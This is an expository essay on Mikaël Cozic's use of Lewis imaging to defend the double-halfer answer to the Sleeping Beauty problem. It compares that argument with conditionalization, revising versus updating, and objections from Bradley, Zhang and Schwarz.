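# Mikaël Cozic's imaging argument for the double-halfer answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem

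## The Sleeping Beauty problem and why conditionalization rules out one half twice

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability about what a rational person should believe when she does not know what day it is. Researchers wake Beauty once or twice, depending on a fair coin toss, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she says how confident she is that the coin landed heads. The two best-known answers are 1/3 and 1/2.

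In *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, the philosopher Mikaël Cozic argues that Beauty's degree of belief in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should stay at 1/2 after the experimenter tells her that it is Monday. He gets this result by replacing conditionalization, the standard rule for changing beliefs given new information, with imaging, a rule David Lewis introduced in 1976.

Cozic presented the argument in Amsterdam on 4 December 2006, with comments by Tijmen Daniels, according to the programme in the Logic List's *4th Paris-Amsterdam Logic Meeting of Young Researchers (PALMYR-4)* (2006). In his abstract, he set out to reconcile two conflicting intuitions, one due to Lewis and the other to the philosopher Adam Elga. A conference version followed in June 2007 at a meeting in Brussels on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge, and dblp's *11th TARK 2007* (2007) lists it at pages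 112 to 117 of the proceedings. The journal article, also titled *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty*, came out in 2011 in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*. In its abstract, Cozic words the claim a little more carefully than he did for the talk, writing that imaging leads to one half both times "under natural assumptions".

### The experiment

The puzzle entered the philosophical journals with Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. His question concerned only the moment when Beauty first wakes. Lewis replied in 2001, and in his telling, which Mandel (2014), in *Visual representation of rational belief revision*, reprints, the researchers also let Beauty know the day a little later. Cozic works with this longer version. It has three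 moments, and Beauty has a set of beliefs at each:

- On Sunday evening Beauty knows the whole procedure, and the researchers put her to sleep. Her beliefs at this point are P0.
- On Monday morning they wake her without telling her what day it is. Her beliefs are now P1.
- Some time later on Monday they tell her that it is Monday. Her beliefs after this news are P2.

What happens next depends on the coin. If it landed heads, Beauty sleeps until the end of the week. If it landed tails, the researchers wake her again on Tuesday, and because of the drug she cannot tell this waking from the Monday one. In Cozic's version they toss the coin on Sunday evening and keep the result from her. (Nobody needs to own such a drug for the puzzle to arise. As Elga points out, it is enough that Beauty believes the set-up is as described.)

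### Credences over centred worlds

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. On Sunday evening Beauty knows what day it is but not how the coin lands. When she wakes, she is uncertain about both. Her uncertainty about the day is unusual because she could know everything that happens that week, including that the coin lands tails and that she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and still not know which of the two days it is now.

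Philosophers represent this sort of ignorance with centred worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), a centred world is a triple: a possible world, a time in it, and an individual in it. Beauty knows who she is, so for her only the world and the time matter. On waking she has three candidates:

- HM: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- TM: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
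- TT: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

Heads and Tuesday is not a fourth case, because Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads. "Heads" is true only in HM, while "it is Monday" is true in HM and TM. TM and TT belong to the same possible world and differ only in which day it is.

Conditionalization is the usual rule for updating credences on new information. The rule is to drop every possibility that the information excludes and scale up the credences in the rest proportionally until they add up to 1. Suppose a host's credences are 1/2 that a friend came to dinner by train, 1/3 that she came by bus and 1/6 that she came by car. The host then learns that the friend did not take the train. Bus and car had a combined credence of 1/2, so the host divides each by 1/2, which gives 2/3 for bus and 1/3 for car. Bus is still twice as likely as car. In general, the new credence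 in a proposition A after learning E is the old credence in A and E together, divided by the old credence in E.

The double-halfer's problem comes from that fixed ratio. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out TT, and conditionalization requires her credences in HM and TM to keep the same ratio as before.

### What Elga and Lewis share, and where they part

Cozic takes his reconstruction of the dispute from Lewis, who listed a number of propositions as common ground between himself and Elga. Three of them carry the weight:

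- Indifference: P1(TM) = P1(TT). Beauty cannot tell the two tails wakings apart, so on waking she gives them equal credence.
- Conditionalization: P2(heads) = P1(heads given Monday). Beauty gets from her waking beliefs to her later ones by conditionalizing on "it is Monday".
- Fair coin: P0(heads) = P0(tails) = 1/2. On Sunday her credence matches the known chance.

Elga's argument for indifference between TM and TT relies on conditionalization. He has Beauty imagine learning that the coin landed tails. She would then be in TM or TT, which feel the same to her and agree on every fact about how the world goes, so she should divide her credence equally between them. He infers that her credences in the two were already equal when she woke, because he treats her credence after learning something as her earlier credence conditional on it. Cozic applies a principle of indifference directly, so he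 can keep the equality when he later gives up conditionalization.

Elga adds to these shared premises that P2(heads) = 1/2. The researchers have to wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night, after the first waking. Elga argues that the timing of the toss should make no difference to her credence in heads. If Beauty knows that the toss will happen on Monday night, then once she hears that it is Monday, her credence in heads is about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so it ought to be 1/2.

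Elga then works backwards. By conditionalization, P2(heads) = P1(HM) / (P1(HM) + P1(TM)). This equals 1/2 only if Beauty gave HM and TM the same credence when she woke. By indifference, she also gave TM and TT the same credence. The three credences are therefore equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3, and P1(heads) = 1/3.

Lewis instead starts from the premise that P1(heads) = P0(heads). He holds that "only new evidence, centered or uncentered, produces a change in credence", and that what Beauty learns on waking, that she is in one of HM, TM and TT, has no bearing on heads versus tails. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once and what it would be like. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, its value on Sunday for a fair coin. Tails has the other 1/2, so by indifference TM and TT get 1/4 each. When she hears that it is Monday, she conditionalizes on HM or TM, which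 together have credence 3/4, so P2(heads) = (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

Both answers have awkward consequences. On Elga's, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has received no new information (in his sense of evidence that rules out a possible world) and has had no lapse of memory, since the drug comes only after the first waking. He says her credence changes because she now counts her own place in time as relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. She thinks Monday twice as likely as Tuesday, so her overall credence in heads is two thirds of 1/2, or 1/3. Elga accepts that this makes the case a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which someone who is certain of her credence tomorrow, and expects neither new information nor a mishap in the meantime, should hold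 that credence today.

When Lewis's Beauty learns later in the day that it is Monday, her degree of belief in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and the researchers may not have tossed it yet. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls this "a bitter pill to swallow" and reports that many find Lewis's position implausible because of it. Thirders follow Elga, Lewisian halfers follow Lewis and accept the rise to 2/3, and double-halfers stay at 1/2 throughout.

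### Why heads has to gain

When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises by 1/6 in both accounts, from 1/3 to 1/2 for Elga and from 1/2 to 2/3 for Lewis. Conditionalization reduces her credence in TT to zero and divides it between HM and TM in proportion to their prior credences. In Elga's account, TT had 1/3 and HM and TM were equally likely, so HM gains half of 1/3, which is 1/6. In Lewis's account, TT had only 1/4, but HM was twice as likely as TM, so HM gains two thirds of 1/4, which is also 1/6, and TM gains the remaining 1/12.

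Cozic, following Lewis, presents the figure of 1/6 as a direct consequence of conditionalization. That is not quite right. Write h for Beauty's credence in heads on waking. By indifference TM and TT each have (1 − h)/2, and conditionalizing on Monday then gives

P2(heads) = 2h / (1 + h).

The gain is this minus h, which is h(1 − h)/(1 + h). It equals 1/6 only when h is 1/3 or 1/2. A Beauty who woke with a credence of 2/5 in heads would gain 6/35, a little more than 1/6. So the exact gain depends on the premises peculiar to Elga and to Lewis as well as on those they share.

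The exact size of the gain hardly matters for Cozic's argument, because the gain is above zero for every h strictly between 0 and 1. If Beauty keeps indifference and conditionalization, she therefore can't give heads the same credence in that range before and after the news, whether it is one half or one third. The result barely depends on indifference. If Beauty conditionalizes and gives TT any credence above zero, her credence in heads will rise when TT is ruled out.

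Cozic finds both of the opposed premises attractive. It seems right that Beauty should give heads a credence of one half once she knows it is Monday, and that waking up, which she fully expected, should not change her credence in heads. But Elga's premise, Lewis's premise and the three they share cannot all be true, so anyone who keeps both of the opposed premises must give up at least one of the shared ones.

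The fair-coin premise is very hard to give up. If Beauty kept the other four premises, her credence in heads would have to be 1/3 on Sunday evening, before anything unusual has happened, even though she knows the coin is fair. Indifference is almost as hard to give up. If heads has credence 1/2 when she wakes and still has 1/2 after she conditionalizes, then TM must also have had 1/2 when she woke, which leaves zero for TT. Beauty would then be certain on waking that it was not Tuesday, although a Tuesday waking would feel exactly the same to her.

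That leaves conditionalization, the premise Cozic rejects. He cites Christopher Meacham and Nick Bostrom as earlier double-halfers and claims only to have a different argument for the position.

| Position | P1 of HM, TM, TT | P1(heads) | P2(heads) | Keeps Elga's premise | Keeps Lewis's premise | Rule on hearing "it is Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | yes | no | conditionalization |
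| Lewisian halfer | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | no | yes | conditionalization |
| Double-halfer (Cozic) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | yes | imaging |

Cozic's choice is less arbitrary than it may look, because conditionalization has independent problems with news about the time, of which he names two. First, beliefs can only become more concentrated, so a possibility with credence 0 can never regain any credence, and a certainty survives any news compatible with it. Second, when the news contradicts something the person was certain of, the rule is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. These features do little harm when the belief is about a fixed fact, such as the atomic number of lead, but they matter when it is about the time. A professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon should no longer be certain of this half an hour later, but conditionalization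 cannot remove that certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending or supplementing for beliefs of this kind.

It is less clear how far this helps with Beauty. The breakdown happens between Sunday and Monday, when she goes from being certain that it is Sunday to being certain that it is not. Neither Elga nor Lewis conditionalizes between those two days; each fixes her waking credences by other means. When she later learns that it is Monday, nothing she was certain of on waking turns out false. The news excludes TT but leaves HM and TM, which both already had positive credence, so conditionalization gives a definite answer. Cozic says only that the general difficulties are a prima facie reason to look harder at the use of conditionalization here.

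Cozic also needs a rule to replace conditionalization, since without one Beauty's credences after she learns that it is Monday are undetermined. Given Lewis's premise and indifference, she wakes with credence 1/2 in HM and 1/4 in each of TM and TT. When she learns that it is Monday, the 1/4 on TT must be redistributed. Conditionalization moves most of it to HM, but heads stays at 1/2 only if all of it moves to TM. Cozic moves it there by imaging, a rule Lewis himself proposed but, as Mandel remarks, did not apply to Sleeping Beauty.

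## How imaging works and how it gives one half both times

Lewis devised imaging while working on conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then C". Several philosophers had hoped that the probability of such a sentence is the conditional probability of C given A. In 1976 Lewis proved that no conditional can behave like this in general, except in a language too poor to describe three mutually exclusive possibilities. He then worked out what determines the probability of a conditional as Robert Stalnaker understood it. For Stalnaker, "if A, then C" is true in a world just when C is true in the closest A-world, meaning the world most similar overall among those where A holds. The probability of the conditional is therefore the total probability of all the worlds whose closest A-world is one where C is true. Imaging on A moves the probability of every world to its closest A-world, and the resulting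 probability of C equals the probability of the conditional.

Stated exactly, the rule for someone with credences P who images on A is:

new credence in w = the sum of P(w′) over all worlds w′ whose closest A-world is w.

Imaging on A moves all the probability of each world where A is false to its closest A-world, so the total stays at 1. A world where A is true is its own closest A-world, so it keeps the probability it had. The definition requires every world to have exactly one closest A-world. Cozic adopts this assumption and notes that Lewis rejected it in his own theory of conditionals, which allows for ties and for series of ever closer worlds with no closest member. The three centred worlds can't form an endless series, but two of them could be equally close to the third.

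Lewis thought that imaging and conditionalization could each claim to be the smallest change that makes A certain. Conditionalization preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the worlds where A is true, while imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds" (Lewis, quoted in Eva and Hartmann 2017, *Imaging Uncertainty*). Imaging moves the probability of an excluded world no further than necessary. Conditionalization in effect spreads it over all the remaining worlds, however dissimilar, in proportion to the probability they already had.

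### An apple, a banana and the two rules

To show how much the results of imaging and conditionalization can differ, Cozic describes a basket that may hold an apple, a banana, both or neither. Someone is certain that it holds at least one fruit. She gives credence 1/3 each to "both", "apple only" and "banana only", and 0 to the empty basket. Then she learns that there is no banana. If she conditionalizes, she rules out "both" and "banana only". "Apple only" is the only remaining possibility with any credence, so its credence rises to 1, while that of the empty basket stays at 0.

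If she images, she has to ask which banana-free state is closest to each of the states she has lost. Cozic's answer is to take the banana away and leave everything else alone. The closest state to "both" is then "apple only", and the closest to "banana only" is the empty basket. "Apple only" keeps its own 1/3 and gains another, which makes 2/3, while the empty basket rises from 0 to 1/3. Imaging has reopened a possibility that she had ruled out, as conditionalization never could. (Whether this is sensible depends on whether the banana was never there or somebody has removed it, and Cozic's case for using imaging turns on that difference.)

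Her credence that the basket holds an apple was 2/3 before the news. Conditionalization raises it to 1, because a basket with at least one fruit and no banana must contain an apple. Imaging leaves it at 2/3, because the probability of each excluded state moves to a state that agrees with it about whether there is an apple. In general, if every world agrees with its closest A-world on some question, imaging on A leaves the credences about that question unchanged. For Beauty, the coin corresponds to the apple and the day to the banana.

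### From either premise to one half

"It is Monday" excludes only one of Beauty's three centred worlds, TT, so to image on it she needs to know only which Monday-world is closest to TT. Cozic takes this to be TM.

On Lewis's premise, Beauty wakes with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in HM, TM and TT. When she images on Monday:

- HM keeps its 1/2.
- TM keeps its 1/4 and gains the 1/4 from TT, which makes 1/2.
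- TT falls to 0.

So P2(heads) = 1/2, which is Elga's premise.

The argument also works backwards from Elga's premise that HM and TM each have probability 1/2 after Beauty hears the news. Imaging on the news leaves the probability of HM unchanged, so HM already had 1/2 when she woke, and P1(heads) = 1/2. TM's 1/2 after the news is the sum of what TM and TT had before it, and by indifference each had 1/4. These are the same waking credences that follow from Lewis's premise. Elga's own backward argument led to 1/3 because conditionalizing on the news raises the probability of heads, so he had to undo an increase that doesn't occur under imaging.

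Indifference now affects only how Beauty divides her credence in tails between the two days, not her credence in heads. If she woke with 1/2 in HM, 3/8 in TM and 1/8 in TT, she would still have 1/2 in HM and 1/2 in TM after learning that it is Monday and updating by imaging. Critics who doubt that she should treat the two tails wakings alike would therefore need a different objection to Cozic's result.

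Thirders cannot adopt imaging and keep both of their answers, which are 1/3 for heads on waking and 1/2 on learning that it is Monday. If Beauty wakes with credence 1/3 in each centred world and then images on the news that it is Monday, HM stays at 1/3 and TM rises to 2/3. She would then think tails twice as likely as heads, which contradicts the premise from which Elga derived 1/3. Lewis's 1976 illustration of imaging, which Eva and Hartmann repeat, has the same numbers. Three worlds have probability 1/3 each, learning rules out the third, and the second is the closest remaining world to it. Conditionalization gives the two remaining worlds 1/2 each, while imaging gives the first 1/3 and the second 2/3.

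Given Cozic's assumption about closeness, imaging makes P1(heads) and P2(heads) equal, whatever their value, so this does not prove that 1/3 is wrong on waking. The value of 1/2 comes from the fair coin together with either Lewis's premise or Elga's.

### The closest Monday to a tails Tuesday

In the conference version of his paper Cozic calls it "rather natural" to suppose that TM is the closest Monday-world to TT, and gives no further reason. A good deal depends on it, and one can measure how much by relaxing it. In general imaging, a version of the rule that Eva and Hartmann trace to Peter Gärdenfors in 1982, the probability of an excluded world can go to several worlds in shares. Let a share s of TT's probability go to HM and the remaining 1 − s to TM. If Beauty woke with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, then

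P2(heads) = 1/2 + s/4.

| Share s going from TT to HM | P2(heads) | Judgement behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | TM alone is closest to TT |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | HM and TM tie, and each gets an equal share |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | HM and TM tie, and each gets a share in proportion to its earlier credence |
| 1 | 3/4 | HM alone is closest to TT |

Cozic's answer requires s to be exactly 0. A share of one tenth would already lift heads to 0.525.

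The row for s = 2/3 gives Lewis's answer. The philosopher James Joyce proposed the proportional split, arguing that someone who thought one of the tied worlds more likely than another still has her reasons for thinking so. In Eva and Hartmann's example, Ettie has credence 0.4 in fish and chips, 0.2 in tofu and chips, and 0.4 in a rice dish that she thinks equally similar to both. She then learns that there will be chips. If she split the 0.4 from the rice equally, she would end with 0.6 for fish and 0.4 for tofu. Fish would no longer be twice as likely as tofu, although she has learned nothing about either. A proportional split gives 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps the ratio. Conditionalization gives the same credences, and Eva and Hartmann point out that the two rules always give the same result when all the surviving worlds count as equally close. So a Lewisian halfer could accept proportional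 imaging and still reach 2/3 if she thought HM and TM equally similar to TT, and she would then disagree with Cozic only about similarity.

Cozic could give a better argument on that question than naturalness. TM differs from TT only in the day. HM differs from TT in the day and also in how the coin landed, along with everything that follows from the coin, such as whether the researchers wake Beauty a second time. So TM is closer to TT however one weighs the coin against the day. One can put the same point as a conditional. Suppose the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday. If it were Monday instead, it seems obvious that the coin would still have landed tails, since changing the day is no reason to change the coin.

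This argument assumes that the wakings should be compared by coin and day, but they could be compared in other ways. HM and TT are each Beauty's last waking in the experiment, and TM is not. That resemblance seems slight compared with the one between TM and TT, which are two moments in a single history and agree about every event in it. A more serious alternative is to compare the wakings only by what they are like for Beauty. All three are then exactly alike, so HM and TM tie, and s is 1/2 or 2/3 depending on how she splits the tie. But Stalnaker and Lewis had in mind a similarity between ways the world might be, and this alternative replaces it with the sameness of Beauty's evidence. Someone who thinks evidence should decide the matter would do better to object to imaging itself.

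The assumption is harder to defend if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, as Elga imagined when he argued for his premise. The closest Monday to a tails Tuesday would then be a day before the toss. The coin would still be going to land tails, because a centred world by definition includes a complete history, future as well as past, and TM has the same history as TT. Anyone who thinks the future is open until the coin lands may not be satisfied with this, and could regard HM and TM as equally close to TT. If TT's probability were split equally between them, Beauty's credence in heads would move from 1/2 to 5/8. Cozic's Sunday toss avoids this difficulty, but Elga's premise is most persuasive when the toss comes later.

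### Mandel's conditional and Lewis's silence

Mandel thinks that imaging arguably applies to Beauty, but his own answer on waking is 1/3, which he derives using a Stalnaker conditional. He thinks the question to ask Beauty on Sunday is how probable it is that, if she were to have one of the experiment's wakings, the coin would have come up heads. A Monday waking is certain and a Tuesday waking has probability 1/2, so he gives Monday two thirds of the probability. He multiplies this by 1/2 for heads and gets 1/3.

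But if this is a Stalnaker conditional, Lewis's 1976 theorem applies to it, and its probability equals the probability of heads after imaging. On Sunday Beauty gives heads and tails 1/2 each. The closest waking to a Sunday on which the coin lands heads is HM. The closest to a Sunday on which it lands tails is TM, or perhaps TM and TT in a tie, and the coin lands tails in both. Heads therefore keeps its probability of 1/2, and Mandel's conditional has probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Cozic assumes that waking leaves Beauty's credence in heads unchanged, but he could have derived this by the same calculation, imaging from Sunday to Monday, as long as the closest wakings keep the result of the coin toss. If TM and TT tie and Beauty splits the probability of tails equally between them, he can also derive her indifference between the two.

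Lewis's answer of 2/3, which he reached by conditionalizing, is consistent with his earlier view of imaging. In his 1976 paper, he used imaging to describe what happens when someone supposes that A is true in order to assess a conditional, and he held that a person who actually learns A should conditionalize if she can. Beauty actually learns that it is Monday, and nothing prevents her from conditionalizing on it. Cozic is therefore using imaging in a way that its inventor had advised against. The 1976 paper also counts against Eva and Hartmann's inclusion of Lewis among those who treated imaging as a possible way of responding to evidence.

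## Is "it is Monday" the kind of news that calls for imaging?

Lewis doubted that imaging suits someone who actually learns something, and Joyce has raised a similar doubt. Eva and Hartmann report his argument that imaging is not a genuine response to evidence, because it can discard what a person already knew. Cozic answers that the right rule depends on whether the news is about a situation that has stayed the same or about a change. He argues that people should image on news of a change, and that "it is Monday" is such news.

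### Revising and updating

The distinction comes from research on databases. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) ask how to add a new fact to a stock of statements about the world. Earlier work had started from the AGM postulates of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that no single set of postulates suits every case, and they show that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to fit what they call updating. Revising is taking in new information about a static world, while updating is bringing a description up to date because the world has changed, as when a clerk enters an employee's 5% raise or a robot records the effects of its own actions.

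Cozic applies this to his basket of fruit. "There is no banana" calls for revising, while "there is no more banana, if there was any" calls for updating, and only the second allows for the basket to be empty. His worry that conditionalization never restores an excluded world therefore matters only for updating. Baratgin and Politzer (2006), in *Is the mind Bayesian?*, likewise hold that the Bayesian model covers revising but not updating, and that Lewis's rule is a suitable alternative for updating. Cozic writes that, to his knowledge, Jean Baratgin was the first to connect Sleeping Beauty with updating.

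The case for two rules is convincing where the news reopens a possibility, but "it is Monday" reopens none for Beauty. On waking, she considers HM, TM and TT possible. If she revises on "it is Monday", she keeps HM and TM. If she updates, HM and TM stay as they are and TT becomes TM, which leaves her with the same two possibilities. Both procedures therefore give her the same outright beliefs, and the dispute is only over how much credence HM and TM should have.

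### What Walliser and Zwirn prove

Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates don't cover degrees of belief, so Cozic relies on a result that Bernard Walliser and Denis Zwirn published in 2002, which he places "at the very core" of his argument. Walliser and Zwirn turn the postulates for revising and for updating into axioms about probabilities, and then ask which rules of belief change satisfy them. Cozic reads their result as showing that a person should conditionalize when revising and image when updating.

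Walliser and Zwirn show that a family of rules they call general conditioning, which includes conditionalization, satisfies the weaker axioms for revising. Another family, general imaging, which includes Lewis's rule, satisfies the weaker axioms for updating. To single out conditionalization for revising, Walliser and Zwirn need stronger axioms, equivalent to a system by David Miller and Karl Popper. These axioms yield an extended version of conditionalization that gives an answer even when the news had probability zero. So one of Cozic's two complaints about conditionalization, that it breaks down on news the person had ruled out, can be fixed without imaging.

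General imaging also allows the proportional split between HM and TM that gives Lewis's 2/3 for heads, so even if the Monday news calls for updating, the axioms alone do not imply 1/2. Cozic still needs TM to be the only closest Monday-world. Walliser and Zwirn did not apply their theorem as he does, and he notes in his acknowledgments that their view of Sleeping Beauty differs from his.

### A change that is already over

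Beauty's news seems at first to be about a change. Her possibilities are centred worlds, so the day is part of her situation, and her situation changes when the day does. The experimenter tells her which day it is.

Cozic sees a problem with the timing of the Monday news, because nothing relevant changes between Beauty's waking and the experimenter's announcement. When she wakes and realises that it is Monday or Tuesday, she learns of a change, since it was Sunday when she fell asleep. But it was already Monday when she woke, and the announcement only narrows down what she knew, which looks like revising. On the other hand, it narrows down something that she learned by updating. Cozic concludes that the distinction between revising and updating is "underspecified" for two successive pieces of news about one earlier change. He writes that if the Monday news calls for revising, "our case for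 double-halfers collapses".

Cozic offers an example with the same structure rather than a general answer, and he thinks updating is clearly right the second time in it as well. A person gives credence 1/4 to each of four possible contents of a basket: apple and banana, apple and coconut, apple only, and banana and coconut. Somebody then takes out any banana and any coconut. The person first learns only that there is no longer a banana in the basket, and later that there is no longer a coconut either.

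| Contents of the basket | At the start | After the banana news (imaging) | After the coconut news, by imaging | After the coconut news, by conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and banana | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple and coconut | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple only | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Banana and coconut | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coconut only | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

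(The two remaining combinations, all three fruits and a banana alone, have credence 0 throughout.)

Cozic takes it as clear that she should image on the banana news, so apple and banana becomes apple only, and banana and coconut becomes coconut only. If she images again on the coconut news, she ends with 3/4 for apple only and 1/4 for an empty basket. If she conditionalizes instead, she becomes certain that the basket holds an apple. That can't be right, because there was one chance in four that the basket never had an apple, and removing a coconut doesn't add one. Cozic adds that imaging gives the same result whether she hears the news in two parts or all at once.

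Cozic says Beauty's case is similar in three ways: the change takes place before the first piece of news, both pieces of news are about that change, and the second refines the first. He claims only that the example gives "some support" to treating the Monday news as updating.

### Where the coconut differs from Tuesday

All three similarities are real, but imaging is right for the basket for a different reason. After the banana news, the person still gives credence 1/2 to there being a coconut in the basket, although somebody has taken it out by then. She has updated her beliefs about bananas, but her beliefs about coconuts still describe the basket as it was at the start. When she hears about the coconut, she has to apply the removal to each of these old descriptions. "Coconut only" becomes "empty" because removing the coconut from a basket with nothing else in it leaves it empty. Imaging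 shifts her credence to match the change in the basket.

TT is not an out-of-date description in this sense. If Beauty is in TT, it is Tuesday, and nothing that happens will make that day a Monday. On waking, she considered TT possible because she had already allowed for the time that might have passed. When she hears that it is Monday, she learns that she was never in TT.

The basket example does not even require imaging if the person allows for the removal in advance. Suppose that after the banana news she gives a probability of 1/2 to somebody having also taken out any coconut, whatever the basket held. She has eight equally likely cases, since each of the four possible original baskets may or may not have had any coconut removed. The news that the removal took place leaves four cases, three in which the basket now holds only an apple and one in which it is empty. Conditionalization therefore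 gives her 3/4 and 1/4, the same figures that Cozic obtained by imaging.

Beauty is in this better-prepared position from the moment she wakes, because she already allows that either one or two nights may have passed since Sunday. News that the coconut had been removed didn't change the apple's probability, because the removal was independent of whether there was an apple. But the number of nights depends on the coin. If the coin landed heads, Beauty can only be waking after one night. If it landed tails, her waking credences make one night and two nights equally likely. News that one night has passed therefore favours heads by two to one, which gives heads a probability of 2/3.

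A double-halfer can answer that Beauty was going to wake on Monday however the coin landed, so learning that this is the Monday waking should give her no evidence about the coin. This argument has some force, but it is a reason to discount evidence about one's place in time. It doesn't depend on anything having changed, and the basket example doesn't support it.

### Bradley's test

The philosopher Darren Bradley offers a way to settle the question that Cozic leaves underspecified. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, separates two ways of coming to believe that one is at a certain place or time. A passenger on a rollercoaster can see the top of the loop ahead and knows that he will reach it. When he gets there, he acquires a new belief, "I am at the top", but learns nothing he was unsure of. Bradley calls this belief mutation and argues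 that it should leave beliefs about the rest of the world alone. Someone who is unsure where he is and then finds out should conditionalize, which may change his other beliefs. Bradley (2013), in *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, gives the example of a person who wonders what time it is and conditionalizes when he looks at his watch, unlike a person who watches the hands of a clock go round in a silent room.

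Bradley gives a more exact criterion in a later paper, *Self-Locating Belief and Updating on Learning*. He calls a case Discovery when the person is certain that the truth value of what she learns does not change over the period in question, and he holds that conditionalizing is right in such cases. Beauty's news meets this condition because, although she may not know on waking whether it is Monday, she knows that it will still be the same day when the experimenter speaks to her. On Bradley's view, her credence in heads should therefore stay at 1/2 when she wakes, because she expected the change from Sunday, and rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

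Cozic's basket is not a counterexample to Bradley's test, because the test makes sense only for beliefs that are current when the period begins. The coconut is already gone when the first news arrives, so "there is no coconut" keeps the same truth value between the two announcements. Conditionalizing still goes wrong, because the person's beliefs about coconuts were already out of date at the first announcement. Beauty's beliefs are current when her period begins, so her news counts as revising under the test.

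### Zhang's unchanged coin

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), the Oxford physicist Jiaxuan Zhang objects to Cozic by name. Zhang agrees that imaging can be better than conditionalization when something really changes, such as the time on a clock or the number of balls in a box. But Beauty is asked about the coin, and if the researchers toss it on Sunday, it doesn't change afterwards. Zhang concludes that Beauty should conditionalize, and so accepts 2/3 after the Monday news.

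Cozic has a good reply to this. Imaging does not require the thing asked about to change. In the two-fruit basket, removing the banana should leave the credence in an apple unchanged precisely because nobody touches the apple. If "it is Monday" is news of a change in the day, the fact that the coin has not changed is a reason to keep the credence in heads at 1/2. Beauty also cannot use one rule for the day and another for the coin, because once TT is eliminated, heads is just HM, and a single rule has to fix the credences of HM and TM together.

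However, the reply works only if the news calls for updating. A coin under a cup does not change either, but a glimpse of it should still alter one's credence in heads. Zhang's stronger objection would have been Cozic's own difficulty, that the day, like the coin, does not change between waking and the announcement.

### Imaging from Sunday

Cozic calls Beauty's waking "a true updating context", so by his own reasoning she should image when she wakes. That would keep heads at 1/2, as with Mandel's conditional. But Lewis's rule, as Cozic states it, moves the whole 1/2 from tails-and-Sunday to a single closest waking. If that waking is TM, Beauty wakes certain that it is Monday and learns nothing from the experimenter's announcement. If it is TT, she wakes certain that it is Tuesday if the coin landed tails. Either way, P1(TM) and P1(TT) differ, so Cozic has given up the indifference he said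 he would keep.

He can avoid this by letting TM and TT tie and splitting the probability equally between them. According to Eva and Hartmann, Joyce calls this version of the rule Laplacian imaging. But he then has to give up the assumption that every world has a unique closest alternative, and explain why Tuesday is as close to Sunday as Monday is.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz faces the same choice, though his rule doesn't use closeness. In *How to change one's mind*, Schwarz (2008) distinguishes learning about one's present situation from adjusting to a change in it, and notes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's tradition calls the adjustment "update". He adds that the two nearly always go together in practice, so the rule in *Changing minds in a changing world* (Schwarz 2012) combines them. It first shifts the probability of each centred world to its successor, the next point in the same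 life at which information arrives, and then conditionalizes on the new evidence. If someone's credences in three worlds are in the ratio 5:4:1 and the evidence rules out the third world's successor, their credences in the other two successors end up in the ratio 5:4.

If each Sunday world has one successor, on Monday, this rule makes Beauty certain on waking that it is Monday, just as strict imaging does. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, calls that view "steadfast halfing" and rejects it. If the coin landed tails, the researchers reset Beauty's mind on Monday night, so she will believe on Tuesday morning whatever she came to believe on Monday morning. He concludes that tails-and-Sunday has two successors. A world with several successors has to divide its probability among them, as Schwarz (2015) had argued in *Belief update across fission* for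 people who split in two. If the split is equal, Beauty wakes with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as in Cozic's answer.

The two rules diverge when Beauty is told that it is Monday. Schwarz's rule only moves probability forward in time within a life, and each waking now has one successor, a later moment on the same day. TT's probability therefore moves from Tuesday morning to later on Tuesday. Learning that it is Monday then rules TT out, and the probability of heads rises to 2/3. Cozic's second use of imaging instead moves TT's probability from Tuesday back to Monday.

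If Cozic skipped the intermediate step and had Beauty image from Sunday directly on "it is Monday", her credence in heads would be 1/2. Schwarz considers a Beauty who learns the day as soon as she wakes, and asks which policy she should choose on Sunday to make her later beliefs as accurate as possible. He weights each possible waking by its probability, splitting the weight of tails equally between the two tails wakings, and finds that the best credence in heads on hearing "Monday" is still 2/3.

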